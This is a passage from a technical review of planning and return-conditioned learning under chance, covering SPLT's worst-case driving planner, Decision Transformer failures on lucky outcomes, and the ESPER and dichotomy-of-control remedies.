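The SPLT (separated latent trajectory) Transformer uses two models. The policy model predicts the agent's next action, and the world model predicts the next state, reward and return. Each is a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a recorded stretch of driving into a latent variable and a decoder uses this variable to help reconstruct the actions or, in the world model, their consequences.

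Each latent variable has at most four binary digits, so it can take at most 2⁴ = 16 values. Villaflor and colleagues intend the policy variable to represent driving styles, such as following closely or keeping a distance, and the world variable to represent what the surroundings do, such as an oncoming car turning across the junction. The planner can try every combination, since there are at most 16 · 16 = 256. Both values stay fixed for the whole plan, so the computation grows linearly with the planning horizon. It would grow exponentially if the possibilities branched at every step.

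For driving style i and world response j, the two decoders take turns predicting an action and its consequences, which gives a predicted return R̂ᵢⱼ. The planner then solves

max_i min_j R̂ᵢⱼ

It finds each style's lowest return over all the world responses and picks the style whose lowest return is highest. The agent carries out the first action and plans again.

The planner tests each driving style against every world response, so it can't choose fast driving for a clear road and cautious driving for a braking car before it knows which one it will meet. The policy decoder can react to the traffic, but only through states that the plan has already reached. This restriction has much the same effect as the non-anticipativity constraint in stochastic programming.

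### The braking car

Villaflor and colleagues first tested the method on a simple driving task. The agent follows another car along a straight road and can only accelerate or slow down. Half the time, the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment to stop just before the 70-metre mark. Otherwise it speeds up and keeps going. The agent cannot tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for the distance it covers in 10 seconds and loses 100 if it crashes. The training data consisted of about 100,000 steps from controllers ranging from cautious to aggressive enough to crash sometimes.

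The table shows results averaged over three training seeds, with 100 trials in the braking task. It also includes results from two harder tests described below. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions. Implicit Q-Learning learns the values of actions from the recorded data and does not search through imagined futures.

| Method | Braking car: trials without a crash | Braking car: return | NoCrash: success rate | Leaderboard: driving score |
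|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 100% | 78.5 | 96.3% | 68.5 |
| SPLT, best world response instead of worst | 69.0% | 46.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 100% | 58.8 | 89.0% | 55.7 |
| Trajectory Transformer, aggressive search | 91.7% | 67.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Decision Transformer, maximum return as target | 50.0% | 28.5 | 92.0% | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 100% | 73.4 | 96.0% | 70.4 |
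| Implicit Q-Learning | 100% | 68.9 | 99.0% | 66.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 100% | 58.0 | 95.3% | 51.7 |

With its default settings, the Trajectory Transformer never crashed but did little better than imitation, which is consistent with a search that considers only the most probable next state. When Villaflor and colleagues let the search keep less probable sequences, it sometimes picked one in which both cars continued at full speed, and the car crashed in about 8 percent of trials. The average return still rose from 58.8 to 67.3, because the gain from driving faster in the other trials outweighed the crashes. The Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked when its target was the highest return in the data.

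The variant of SPLT that takes the best world response gives the clearest evidence of what causes the crashes. It uses the same two models and changes only min_j to max_j, so the planner chooses the traffic's behaviour along with its own. This change lowered the success rate from 100 to 69 percent. Using separate variables for the planner's actions and the traffic is therefore not enough, because a planner can still maximise over both.

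Villaflor and colleagues do not report a version that averages over the world responses, but it would probably have behaved like the worst-case version on this task. The leading car brakes half the time and the penalty for a crash is 100, so driving as fast as possible is bad on average as well as in the worst case. If the car braked only once in a thousand trials, driving fast would probably be the better choice on average, though its worst case would be just as bad.

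### Driving through simulated towns

The other two tests use CARLA, a driving simulator with traffic lights and other vehicles. In NoCrash, the agent learned from about 300,000 steps in one town and then drove 25 routes through dense traffic in another. SPLT succeeded on 96.3 percent of runs, compared with 95.3 percent for imitation and 89.0 percent for the Trajectory Transformer. SPLT's main advantage over imitation was speed, at 2.71 metres per second against 2.51. Implicit Q-Learning beat SPLT on both measures, with 99.0 percent success and a speed of 2.84 metres per second.

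Villaflor and colleagues attribute Implicit Q-Learning's lead to its conservatively trained value estimates. These estimates also average over the recorded next states, as the Bellman equation requires, so the method doesn't need a worst-case rule to avoid planning as if it could choose the traffic's behaviour. In the braking task, however, its return was almost 10 points below SPLT's.

The Leaderboard test adds lane changes, highways and pedestrians, and its score combines route completion with collisions and other infractions. The hand-tuned Decision Transformer scored 70.4, slightly above SPLT's 68.5, but both scores varied by about 4 points or more between seeds, so the difference means little. The Decision Transformer's more serious drawback is that it needs tuning. Villaflor and colleagues had to try several target returns, and the best was 86 percent of the highest recorded return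 in the braking task, 60 percent in NoCrash and 50 percent in Leaderboard. There is no obvious rule for choosing the target, so a designer would need test drives to set it for a new town.

The Trajectory Transformer's poor CARLA results are weaker evidence of joint maximisation than the braking test is. Villaflor and colleagues suspect that its search picked futures with cooperative traffic, but they ran it with the default settings. If these match the published settings, the search could not choose among several next states for the same action. Some of its failures may therefore have another cause, such as errors in the model.

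SPLT has no clear advantage when nothing is random. On a set of deterministic walking and running tasks, it averaged 72.9, compared with 78.9 for the Trajectory Transformer. This agrees with the inequalities in the first section, where joint maximisation and the best achievable return are equal in deterministic environments.

### The cost of planning for the worst

Suppose a bet pays 10 with probability 0.99 and costs 1 otherwise, while declining it pays nothing. The bet is worth 0.99 · 10 − 0.01 · 1 = 9.89 on average, so a planner that averages over outcomes accepts it. A worst-case planner values it at −1 and declines. Because it ignores the probabilities, it would decline even if the chance of losing were one in a billion. A jointly maximising planner ignores them too, so it would buy a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning.

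The worst-case value goes at the lower end of the inequalities from the first section:

max_a min_w R(a, w) ≤ max_a E_w[R(a, w)] ≤ E_w[max_a R(a, w)] ≤ max_{a,w} R(a, w)

The new inequality holds because an action's worst return can't exceed its average return. For the bet, the four values are 0, 9.89, 9.9 and 10. Using the worst case instead of joint maximisation therefore replaces an overestimate with an underestimate, and here the error is far larger.

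A worst-case planner also overpays for insurance. In the earlier example of a 10 percent risk of losing 50, it will pay any premium below 50, although the expected loss is only 5. A jointly maximising planner makes the opposite mistake and pays nothing.

In traffic, almost any movement could end badly if another driver did something strange, so staying put may have the least bad worst case. Li, Nie and colleagues (2023) saw this when they tested SPLT in CARLA for *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments*. SPLT had the best infraction score in both towns, but it stood still in many scenes and completed only 36.7 percent of its routes in the training town and 48.2 percent in a new one. Every other method completed at least 68 percent in both towns. The Trajectory Transformer drove aggressively and committed frequent infractions, yet its overall driving score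 was close to SPLT's, at 58.3 against 57.8 in the training town and 54.8 against 56.4 in the new one.

Li and colleagues compared SPLT with their own method, which imitates the recorded driver wherever the outcome is very uncertain. Their method scored 63.5 and 62.9. In Villaflor and colleagues' Leaderboard test, SPLT completed 94.6 percent of its routes, so it doesn't always freeze. Its caution probably depends on the data and on which world responses the model has learned.

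Adding another response can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a more detailed world model can make the planner more cautious even if the new response is extremely unlikely. But the planner does not protect against a danger that is missing from its set of at most 16 responses.

### Luck in the policy variable

Yang and colleagues object that SPLT doesn't fully separate the agent's choices from chance. The policy encoder reads a whole stretch of driving, including the states, so its latent variable can encode the traffic's behavior as well as the agent's.

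In the braking data, for instance, a driver could stay at full speed past the 70-metre mark only if the leading car didn't brake. The encoder might therefore use one value of the policy variable for episodes in which the driver kept going and the leading car didn't brake. When the planner later selects this value, its own car drives fast, but the leading car may still brake.

A variational autoencoder includes a penalty, weighted by β, that limits how much information the latent variable carries. Yang and colleagues argue that no value of β solves the problem, because the penalty limits information about the agent's actions and about chance alike. With β at 1 or above, the variable carries too little information for the policy to learn varied behaviour, and with β below 1, it can carry information about chance. Villaflor and colleagues used values between 0.0001 and 0.01, because powerful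 decoders tend to ignore the latent variable at higher values.

The objection is valid, but SPLT's selection rule reduces the problem. The predicted return depends on both the policy variable and the world's response. The planner also runs the fast driving style against the response in which the leading car brakes, and the predicted crash counts against that style. A planner that ranked values of a single latent variable by their past returns would have no such check. SPLT's perfect record in the braking task suggests that the check worked there, but it can only work if the world model has learned the dangerous response.

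Information could also leak the other way. The world encoder takes the agent's actions as input, so one of its values might come to represent a slow driver instead of slow traffic. If that value predicted a low return for every driving style, the minimum would be little help in judging which style was better. Villaflor and colleagues did not measure leakage in either direction.

### Best, average and worst in recent planners

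*Gen-Drive* (2024) is a driving planner that generates the future paths of the agent's car and all other road users together as one scene, then scores the scene with a learned reward model. Choosing the highest-scoring of the sampled scenes therefore maximises over the car's path and the traffic's behaviour together. The method also fine-tunes the generator towards high-scoring scenes, which may make cooperative traffic more common in its predictions than on the road.

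Generating the cars' paths together makes sense because drivers react to one another. Suppose signalling raises the chance that a neighbouring driver makes room from 20 to 70 percent. A planner that predicts the neighbour's path without considering the signal misses this influence, while one that picks the best scene assumes the neighbour will certainly make room. The correct value of signalling averages over the neighbour's possible reactions, with a 70 percent chance of room.

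*CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) criticises recent planners for generating several futures and keeping only the one with the highest score. Its planner generates three versions of the next four seconds and extends each to eight seconds with three possible continuations. Within each group of three futures, it scores every plan for the agent's car in all three and averages the scores.

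This averaging covers only the later part of the plan. Each version of the first four seconds also includes the other cars' movements, and the planner picks the version whose best plan has the highest average, so it can still choose favourable traffic for those four seconds. Also, with only three continuations, an event with a probability of 10 percent will be missing from all of them 73 percent of the time.

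On the nuPlan driving benchmark, this scoring raised the overall score to 93.13, from 91.97 for a standard rule that also looked eight seconds ahead. The improvement came from comfort and progress. The collision score, where higher is better, was slightly lower, at 98.26 against 98.73, so the comparison offers little evidence that averaging made the planner safer.

Some planners use a measure between the average and the worst case. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) and *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) use conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst outcomes up to a chosen fraction of the total. At 100 percent, this is the ordinary average, and as the fraction shrinks, the measure approaches the worst case. At 5 percent, the bet above is worth (−1 + 4 · 10) / 5 = 7.8, so the planner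 accepts it. At 1 percent, the bet is worth −1, so the planner declines. In the five-state example, action 1 is worth −10 at both settings, so the planner rejects it.

Both papers apply this measure to the safety distance between cars. This seems sensible because it lets a planner guard strictly against collisions without also planning for the worst journey time. But someone still has to choose the fraction, and a small one requires many sampled futures, since the worst 5 percent of 20 samples is a single future.

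Contingency planning instead prepares for more than one future. According to Zhong and colleagues, such planners typically keep several plans that share their first few seconds and branch later, when the agent knows more. This applies non-anticipativity to driving. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) optimises a normal trajectory together with a fallback that must satisfy safety constraints, so the car can drive efficiently while keeping a safe alternative available. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses one policy for the agent's car and another for its surroundings, including vehicles that may be hidden from view.

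None of these rules helps much if the world model never predicts a crash, because even a worst-case planner would then accept a dangerous manoeuvre. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam footage from shortly before real collisions. Both often predicted that no collision would happen. Their training data consisted almost entirely of drives that ended safely, so nearly all the dangerous situations they learned from had ended without a collision.

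The paper's remedy is to train on real accident videos as well as routine driving. On 200 scenes in which only one of two proposed trajectories succeeded, the new model picked the successful one more reliably than Vista. However, it scored each trajectory on a single predicted future. Better data can teach such a model to predict crashes, but one future per trajectory isn't enough to estimate how likely a crash is.

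## Policies told to achieve a return that was reached by luck

Return-conditioned supervised learning trains a model on recorded episodes to predict which action came next, given the situation and the return that followed. To act, the agent gives the model its current situation and a high return, then takes the action the model predicts. It does not generate and compare possible futures as the driving planners did. If the high returns in the record came partly from luck, the agent will copy gambles that happened to succeed.

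The best-known version is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, the network reads a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions. During training, each return-to-go is the sum of the rewards that actually followed, and the network learns to give the recorded action a high probability. When the agent acts, the designer sets the first return-to-go. If it is 100 and the agent then earns 10, the next is 90. The network never estimates an action's average return, which avoids the instability that often affects such estimates in neural networks.

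### Why conditioning on success amounts to planning

The first section applied Bayes' rule to the ticket game. For any single decision, let π_D be the policy that collected the data. The probability that an episode in the record contains action a and return R is π_D(a) · P(R | a). Dividing by the overall probability of R gives

P(a | R) = π_D(a) P(R | a) / P(R) ∝ π_D(a) P(R | a)

The last step drops P(R) because it is the same for every action. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the trained policy equals this distribution. In a longer episode, the formula holds in each state, and P(R | s, a) averages over later chance events and the later actions of whoever produced the record.

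A crude planner would produce the same distribution. It draws an action from π_D and simulates one random future. If the return is R, it carries out the action, and otherwise it starts again. Like the planner in the first section that ran each candidate once, it searches over combinations of actions and chance outcomes. A return-conditioned network does the equivalent filtering during training, so no search is visible when it acts.

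Filtering episodes by return selects chance outcomes as well as actions. For example, every ticket that returned 100 had a winning draw. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) points out that no policy could generate such a set of episodes in the real environment. The agent can imitate the actions, but it "cannot re-create the luck" (Russo, 2026, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*).

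Conditioning is milder than joint maximisation in one respect. If two actions are equally common in the record and both can yield R, it assigns a higher probability to the one that does so more often. But it doesn't account for how far an action misses the target, so losing 1,000 counts the same as falling short by 1.

### A bandit and a gamble

A two-armed bandit is a choice between two slot-machine arms. In an example from Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, the better arm pays 1 with probability 1 − p and the worse arm pays 1 with probability p, where p is small. Otherwise they pay nothing. The policy that collected the data pulled the better arm with probability only p. Conditioning on a reward of 1 gives

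P(better arm | 1) = p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p] = ½

With p = 0.01, a typical record of 10,000 episodes contains 100 pulls of the better arm, of which 99 succeed, and 9,900 pulls of the worse arm, of which 99 also succeed. Each arm therefore accounts for half of the successes. The resulting policy averages 0.5 for every p, although always pulling the better arm would average 0.99 when p = 0.01. A larger record wouldn't help, because it would contain the two kinds of success in the same proportion. Changing the target return doesn't help either, because the only other return in the record is 0, and a target of 0 makes the agent pull the worse arm almost every time.

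Paster and colleagues' gambling example has three actions, each taken in a third of the training episodes. One is safe and always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average. The first gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the second never pays exactly 1. Of the episodes that paid 1, then, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the first gamble. A policy asked for a return of 1 learns to act in the same proportions, so it averages ⅔ · 1 − ⅓ · 2.5 ≈ −0.17, however much data it learns from.

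The designer in this example asks for a return of 1, which is the best the agent can achieve on average, and one action guarantees it. The policy still gambles because the episodes that match the request include no losing bets. In the experiment, the Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02, while Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the average return of each action, reached 1.0.

Paster and colleagues found the same weakness in two larger games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20 percent chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half the data came from a near-optimal player and half from one that always dropped its pieces in that column, so some recorded wins came from sound play and others depended on the opponent failing to block. The paper reports the Decision Transformer's average result inconsistently, as at most 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in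 a table, where 1 means winning every game. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer won about 57 percent of games, against 70 percent for Conservative Q-Learning. Training it on all 5 million recorded frames instead of 5 percent of them did not change its performance.

### How close to deterministic is close enough?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a guarantee for return-conditioned policies under three conditions. The target return must occur in the record with probability at least α from every starting state, a condition they call return coverage. Each action must have a usual reward and a usual next state, and something else may happen with probability at most ε. The target must also fall by the amount of each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode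 has H steps, the policy's average return falls short of the target by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H²

This bound depends mainly on the ratio ε/α. Something unusual can happen at H points in an episode, so at most a fraction εH of all episodes contain such an accident. If only a fraction α of episodes reach the target, up to εH/α of those could contain one. A policy that copies an episode containing an accident may lose the whole return, which is at most H. When episodes often reach the target and accidents are rare, most of the successful episodes got there through actions that will work again.

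When nothing is random after the start, ε is zero and so is the shortfall. The policy is then optimal if the target is the best achievable return and that return occurs in the record. But even a little randomness weakens the guarantee a lot. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and a tenth of the recorded episodes reach the target. The return can't exceed 100, so the bound is useful only if accidents occur in fewer than one step in 1,200.

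In the bandit, ε is p and α is 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.01, the bound is about 0.525 and the actual shortfall from the target is 0.5, so the theorem can't be improved much. The policy gets no better as p approaches zero, even though the arms become almost deterministic, because the better arm also becomes rarer in the record. If the record contained equally many pulls of each arm, a policy conditioned on a return of 1 would choose the better arm with probability 1 − p.

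Coverage can be a problem even without randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic task with four states in which learning to prefer the better first action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode. For 20 steps, that is ten billion episodes. Dynamic programming needs only a record of the individual transitions, because it can combine good parts of different episodes. A return-conditioned policy that fails in a deterministic task may therefore lack successful examples, and unlike the gambling policy, it could improve with more data.

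### When imitating success is safe

The bandit policy falls well short of the optimum, but it is far better than the policy that produced the record, which averaged 0.02. Russo proves that when success is a yes-or-no event and the goal is to make it as probable as possible, conditioning exactly on success never makes a policy worse. But the improvement can be tiny. If two arms succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505 and each appears equally often in the record, conditioning raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1 percent of the possible gain.

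Russo also shows how to turn numerical returns into successes without distorting the goal. The designer scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. In the ticket game, dividing returns by 100 makes the sure 5 a success 5 percent of the time and the ticket 1 percent of the time. If half the recorded players bought the ticket, a policy conditioned on success buys it with probability 0.01/(0.05 + 0.01), or one in six. Its average return is 4.33, compared with 3 in the record and 1 for the policy conditioned on a return of 100.

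The harm therefore comes from defining success in a way that favours luck. Russo illustrates this with 100 arms. One has an average reward of 0.9 and rarely strays far from it, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards close to 0 or 1. If success means a reward above 0.8, the good arm succeeds about 92 percent of the time and a typical volatile arm about 30 percent. If it means a reward above 0.99, the good arm succeeds about 1.5 percent of the time and a typical volatile arm about 6 percent, so conditioning on success favours the volatile arms. A moderately high threshold can thus speed up learning, but a higher one makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

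An agent can repeat success conditioning, using the improved policy to collect new data each round. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that, under mild conditions, this process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. In the bandit with p = 0.01, the probability of pulling the better arm rises from 0.01 to 0.5, then to 0.99 and 0.9999. With Russo's nearly equal arms, the probability takes about 230 rounds to reach 0.99. Repetition can't correct a bad definition of success. If only a return of 100 counts as success in the ticket game, the agent buys the ticket in every round after the first.

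### Learning several goals from one record

Brun and Sun's result assumes a single, fixed objective. Upside-down reinforcement learning, a close relative of the Decision Transformer, instead trains a policy to obey many commands, such as reaching a given goal in a given number of steps. After each round, it relabels every recorded stretch of behaviour with the goal the agent actually reached and trains the policy to imitate that behaviour.

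This relabelling can spoil a policy that was already optimal. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two goals and two actions. Each action leads to its own goal with probability 0.6 and to the other goal with probability 0.4. The best policy always takes the action that matches the commanded goal, and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the two commands are equally common, its recorded episodes contain equal numbers of both actions. Of the episodes that ended at the first goal, 60 percent used the matching action and 40 percent used the other. The retrained policy copies these proportions, so it succeeds with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, compared with 0.5 for choosing actions at random. Further rounds of retraining do not change this.

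Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain this by splitting each round into two steps. First, pooling the data averages the policies for the different goals. Then conditioning favours the actions that work for the requested goal. Conditioning always helps, but pooling can lose more than conditioning regains. In the two-goal example, pooling turns a perfect choice of action into an even split, and conditioning shifts the split only to 60 to 40. In the paper's own example, the two steps together reduce the reward by about 13 percent. More data or a larger network doesn't help. Pooling is harmless when the goals call for similar actions or take the agent through different states.

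The loss is small when outcomes depend little on chance. If each action reached its own goal 99 percent of the time, one round would reduce the success rate from 99 to about 98 percent. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that such methods are near-optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. The paper treats the Decision Transformer as essentially a single round of the same procedure.

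### Benchmarks with little luck in them

According to a later paper by Štrupl and colleagues, when Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning in 2019, he reserved the simple version for deterministic environments and suggested using expected returns elsewhere. Researchers still used the simple version in environments with some randomness, partly because the randomness was often slight, and it performed well.

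Researchers had little reason to stop using these methods because the standard tests involved little chance. They usually evaluated the methods on Atari video games and on simulated walking and running in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Both are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so a sequence of actions that once earned a high return will earn it again, and a high return is good evidence of good actions. Paster and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer on nine MuJoCo datasets with their own method, ESPER, which replaces the achieved return with an estimate of the average return. The mean score was 62.7 for the Decision Transformer and 64.2 for ESPER. Correcting for luck can't improve scores much when luck barely affects the outcome. The braking-car test exposed the weakness because its outcome depended on chance.

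Successful examples are also fairly trustworthy in language-model training. Developers commonly sample many answers, keep the ones that a checker accepts, and train the model to imitate them. Russo points out that writing text is deterministic in the relevant sense, because choosing a word adds it to the text. An answer can still pass by luck if the checker is unreliable, and in a conversation the user's replies depend on chance.

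Papers from 2025 and 2026 still treat the problem as a limitation of plain return conditioning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists it among the fundamental weaknesses of the Decision Transformer. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes a variant of the problem in games with an opponent, where a high return may mean only that the opponent played badly. An earlier remedy, the Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer, labels actions with the return they would earn against the strongest opponent. This keeps the policy from relying on a weak opponent, but the labels are accurate only if the game itself involves no chance.

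## Training a policy on only the part of the future it controls

In the ticket game, a return of 100 reflects both buying a ticket and a lucky draw, but a policy conditioned on that return can repeat only the purchase. Two methods from 2022, ESPER and dichotomy of control, still train a policy by imitating recorded actions, but they replace the return with a description of the episode that leaves out the draw.

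### Which goals an agent can reach every time

Paster and colleagues let the target be any statistic I(τ) of an episode τ, such as its return, its final state or a label assigned by a network. They call a target z consistently achievable if a policy told to reach z does so in every episode. Their theorem assumes perfect imitation, so that the policy picks each action exactly as often as it occurred in recorded episodes with the same history and with I(τ) = z. A target that occurs in the record is then consistently achievable if and only if

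p(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}) = p(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, I(τ) = z)

at every step. In other words, knowing that the episode reached the target must not change the prediction of the next state.

In the ticket game, "returned 100" fails this test because conditioning on it raises the probability of a winning draw from 1 percent to 100 percent. "Returned at least 5" also fails, since every ticket buyer with a return that high has won. "Bought a ticket" passes because the chance of winning is still 1 percent.

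One direction of the proof uses the fact that the probability of an episode is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The agent's action probabilities match those of the recorded episodes that reached z because it imitates them, and if the condition holds, the transition probabilities match too. The agent therefore produces the same distribution of episodes as the recorded ones that reached z, so its own episodes also reach z.

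To show that the condition is also necessary, Paster and colleagues argue that if the agent always reaches z, knowing that it did so doesn't help predict its episodes. They conclude that the same is true of the recorded episodes, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a player sees a fair coin land and then presses one of two buttons. Either button wins after heads, but only the left one wins after tails. If recorded players press each button half the time, knowing that a player won raises the probability of heads from one half to two thirds. Yet a policy conditioned on winning presses the left button after tails and wins every game. The condition is therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary, because later actions can sometimes make up for bad luck.

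An earlier draft of the theorem required only that the target not improve predictions made from the current state and action, and allowed policies without memory. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample in an environment with no randomness. An agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and all four combinations are equally common in the training data. One label marks the episodes in which the two choices match. A memoryless policy given this label picks 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, so its choices differ in half the episodes. A policy that remembers its first choice can repeat it. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require memory, though they report that memoryless policies work well in practice.

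### ESPER

The return usually fails this test when chance affects the outcome. ESPER, short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations, learns labels that pass it and then calculates the average return for each one.

In the first phase, a clustering network reads the states and actions of each recorded episode and assigns the episode to a cluster I(τ). It trains in alternation with a second network, which predicts the next state:

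L(θ) = E[−β_act log p_θ(a_t | s_t, I(τ)) + β_adv log p_φ(s_{t+1} | s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t, I(τ))]

L(φ) = E[−log p_φ(s_{t+1} | s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t, I(τ))]

The first loss trains the clustering network θ to choose labels that make the recorded actions easy to predict and the next states hard to predict. The second trains the predictor φ to use all the information it has, including the cluster label. Because the predictor keeps relearning, a label can at worst be useless to it. A single label for all episodes would also be useless, and the action term is meant to prevent this. In the ticket game, the ideal clusters are buyers and non-buyers. Splitting the buyers into winners and losers would help the predictor, so the first loss penalizes that split.

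The second phase fits a network that predicts the return from the label. It minimises the squared error, so its best prediction is the average return in each cluster, which is 1 for ticket buyers and 5 for everyone else. The third phase trains an ordinary conditioned policy with these averages in place of the achieved returns. The highest target in the data is now 5, and every episode with that target is a sure payment. In the two-armed bandit with p = 0.01, the targets would be 0.99 and 0.01, and conditioning on 0.99 would select the better arm every time.

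When nothing is random, a cluster label can't help predict the next state, so each episode can have its own cluster. ESPER then becomes ordinary return conditioning.

The table compares each method's best results on the three tasks from the previous section, averaged over three training seeds. The highest possible average is 1 in every task.

| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
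|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Paster and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the weakness of return conditioning, so a large gain over it is expected. The lead over Conservative Q-Learning in the two larger games is more impressive, because that method already averages over chance. Return conditioning's score of 0.80 on Connect Four is the doubtful figure from the previous section. When they repeated that comparison with a small network instead of a transformer, return conditioning scored 0.24 and ESPER again scored 0.99.

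With ESPER, a designer could also set a target and get roughly that result. In 2048, this worked for win rates from about 30 to 80 percent. Reliable targets matter when test runs are expensive, as they were for the driving agents whose target Villaflor and colleagues had to tune by hand. Paster and colleagues also trained several agents with different settings on the gambling task. Agents performed worse when their labels helped the transition predictor, which is direct evidence that the harm came from labels that contained information about luck.

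However, Paster and colleagues warn that the adversarial training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, that many cluster assignments are possible for the same data, and that the method may fail where the transition predictor is poor. They had to tune the weight β_act and the number of clusters for each environment.

Yang and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that ESPER ignores randomness in rewards because its predictor uses only states. This may matter less in practice, since the clustering network in the published pseudocode doesn't take rewards as input either and could detect a lucky reward only through later states and actions. The second objection is that conditioning on an average merges different behaviours that earn the same return. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right with equal success, both groups get the same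 target, and the policy learns a mixture of the two.

### Dichotomy of control

Yang and colleagues' method gives the policy a latent variable z instead of an average return, so equally good behaviours can remain separate. An encoder q(z | τ) computes z from the recorded future, which covers 20 steps in most of the experiments. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions from the history, the current state and z, subject to two constraints:

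MI(r_t; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0

MI(s_{t+1}; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0

MI stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Given the history and the current action, z must not help predict the reward or the next state. It may still contain any amount of information about the agent's own future actions, provided that those actions don't reveal the outcomes of chance events.

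Mutual information is hard to compute for images or robot positions, so the method trains a network f to recognise what really happened. This contrastive objective is

E[f(r_t, s_{t+1}, z, history, s_t, a_t) − log E_{r̃, s̃′} exp f(r̃, s̃′, z, history, s_t, a_t)]

The first term is the score that f gives to the actual reward and next state. The second is computed from its scores for alternatives r̃ and s̃′ drawn at random from the whole dataset. f learns to increase the difference between the two terms, while the encoder learns to reduce it by removing from z whatever information helps f. The full training loss is the policy's prediction error plus β times this difference.

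Even if z is useless, f can do well, because the history and the action already reveal a lot about what comes next. The encoder doesn't affect that part of the score, so reducing the total still reduces the mutual information. But because the total includes that part, the training loss does not show whether the constraints hold. To find out, a designer would have to train another network without z and compare the two.

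At run time, the agent must choose a value of z with a high expected return. Training therefore also produces a prior p(z | s_0), which generates plausible values of z for the starting state, and a value function V(z), which estimates the average return of the recorded episodes with that z. The agent samples several candidates from the prior, keeps the one with the highest V(z), and follows the policy for that z. This is a search over descriptions of the future, which caused the Trajectory Transformer's problems, and it is valid here only if the constraints have kept luck out of z. The search can also select a z whose return V overestimates, as in planner overfitting.

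### Why a penalty on all information is not enough

Yang and colleagues' objection to SPLT was that no weight β on a variational autoencoder's penalty keeps luck out of z while leaving the actions in. The reason becomes clear when the penalised information is split into two sums:

MI(z; τ) = Σ_t MI(z; a_t | history, s_t) + Σ_t MI(z; r_t, s_{t+1} | history, s_t, a_t)

The first sum is information about actions, which the policy needs, and the second is information about luck. Dichotomy of control penalises only the second, while the variational penalty adds β to the loss for every bit of either. Recording a bit about actions reduces the policy's prediction error by one bit but adds β to the penalty, so when β is 1 or above, the encoder cannot lower the total loss by recording actions.

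With β below 1, training rewards the encoder for recording actions, but actions can reveal whether the agent was lucky. Suppose that 90 percent of the winners in the ticket game go out to dinner afterwards, as do 10 percent of the losers, and that dinner doesn't affect the return. If the encoder records dinner along with the purchase, then 90 winners and 990 losers out of 10,000 buyers share the description "bought a ticket, went to dinner". Their average return is 8.3, which is higher than the guaranteed 5. But an agent that selects this description buys a ticket and earns only 1 on average.

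Recording whether a buyer went to dinner takes about 0.49 bits, but only 0.025 of those bits are about the draw. A penalty on the total number of bits therefore barely distinguishes a harmful description from a harmless one, even though those 0.025 bits make the ticket appear eight times as valuable.

In principle, a very flexible encoder could avoid the leak by recording one dinner rule for winning and another for losing, and randomly filling in the rule that the episode didn't test. The description would then be independent of the draw and would take 0.025 fewer bits. So an ordinary penalty with β below 1 discourages the leak, but only very weakly. This may be why the variational method sometimes did as well as dichotomy of control in the experiments.

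### The consistency theorem

Yang and colleagues call a policy consistent for a given z if its average return in the real environment equals V(z). They prove consistency for every z that occurs in the record, under three conditions:

- The rewards and transitions in the data have the same probabilities as in the world, given the history and the action.
- Training is perfect, so V(z) is exactly the average return of recorded episodes with that z, and the policy exactly reproduces their actions.
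- Both mutual-information constraints hold exactly.

The proof resembles the first half of Paster and colleagues' argument. Because z does not improve predictions of rewards and next states, the recorded episodes with a given z look as if they came from one policy acting in the real environment. The trained policy is that policy, so its average return equals the average return of those episodes.

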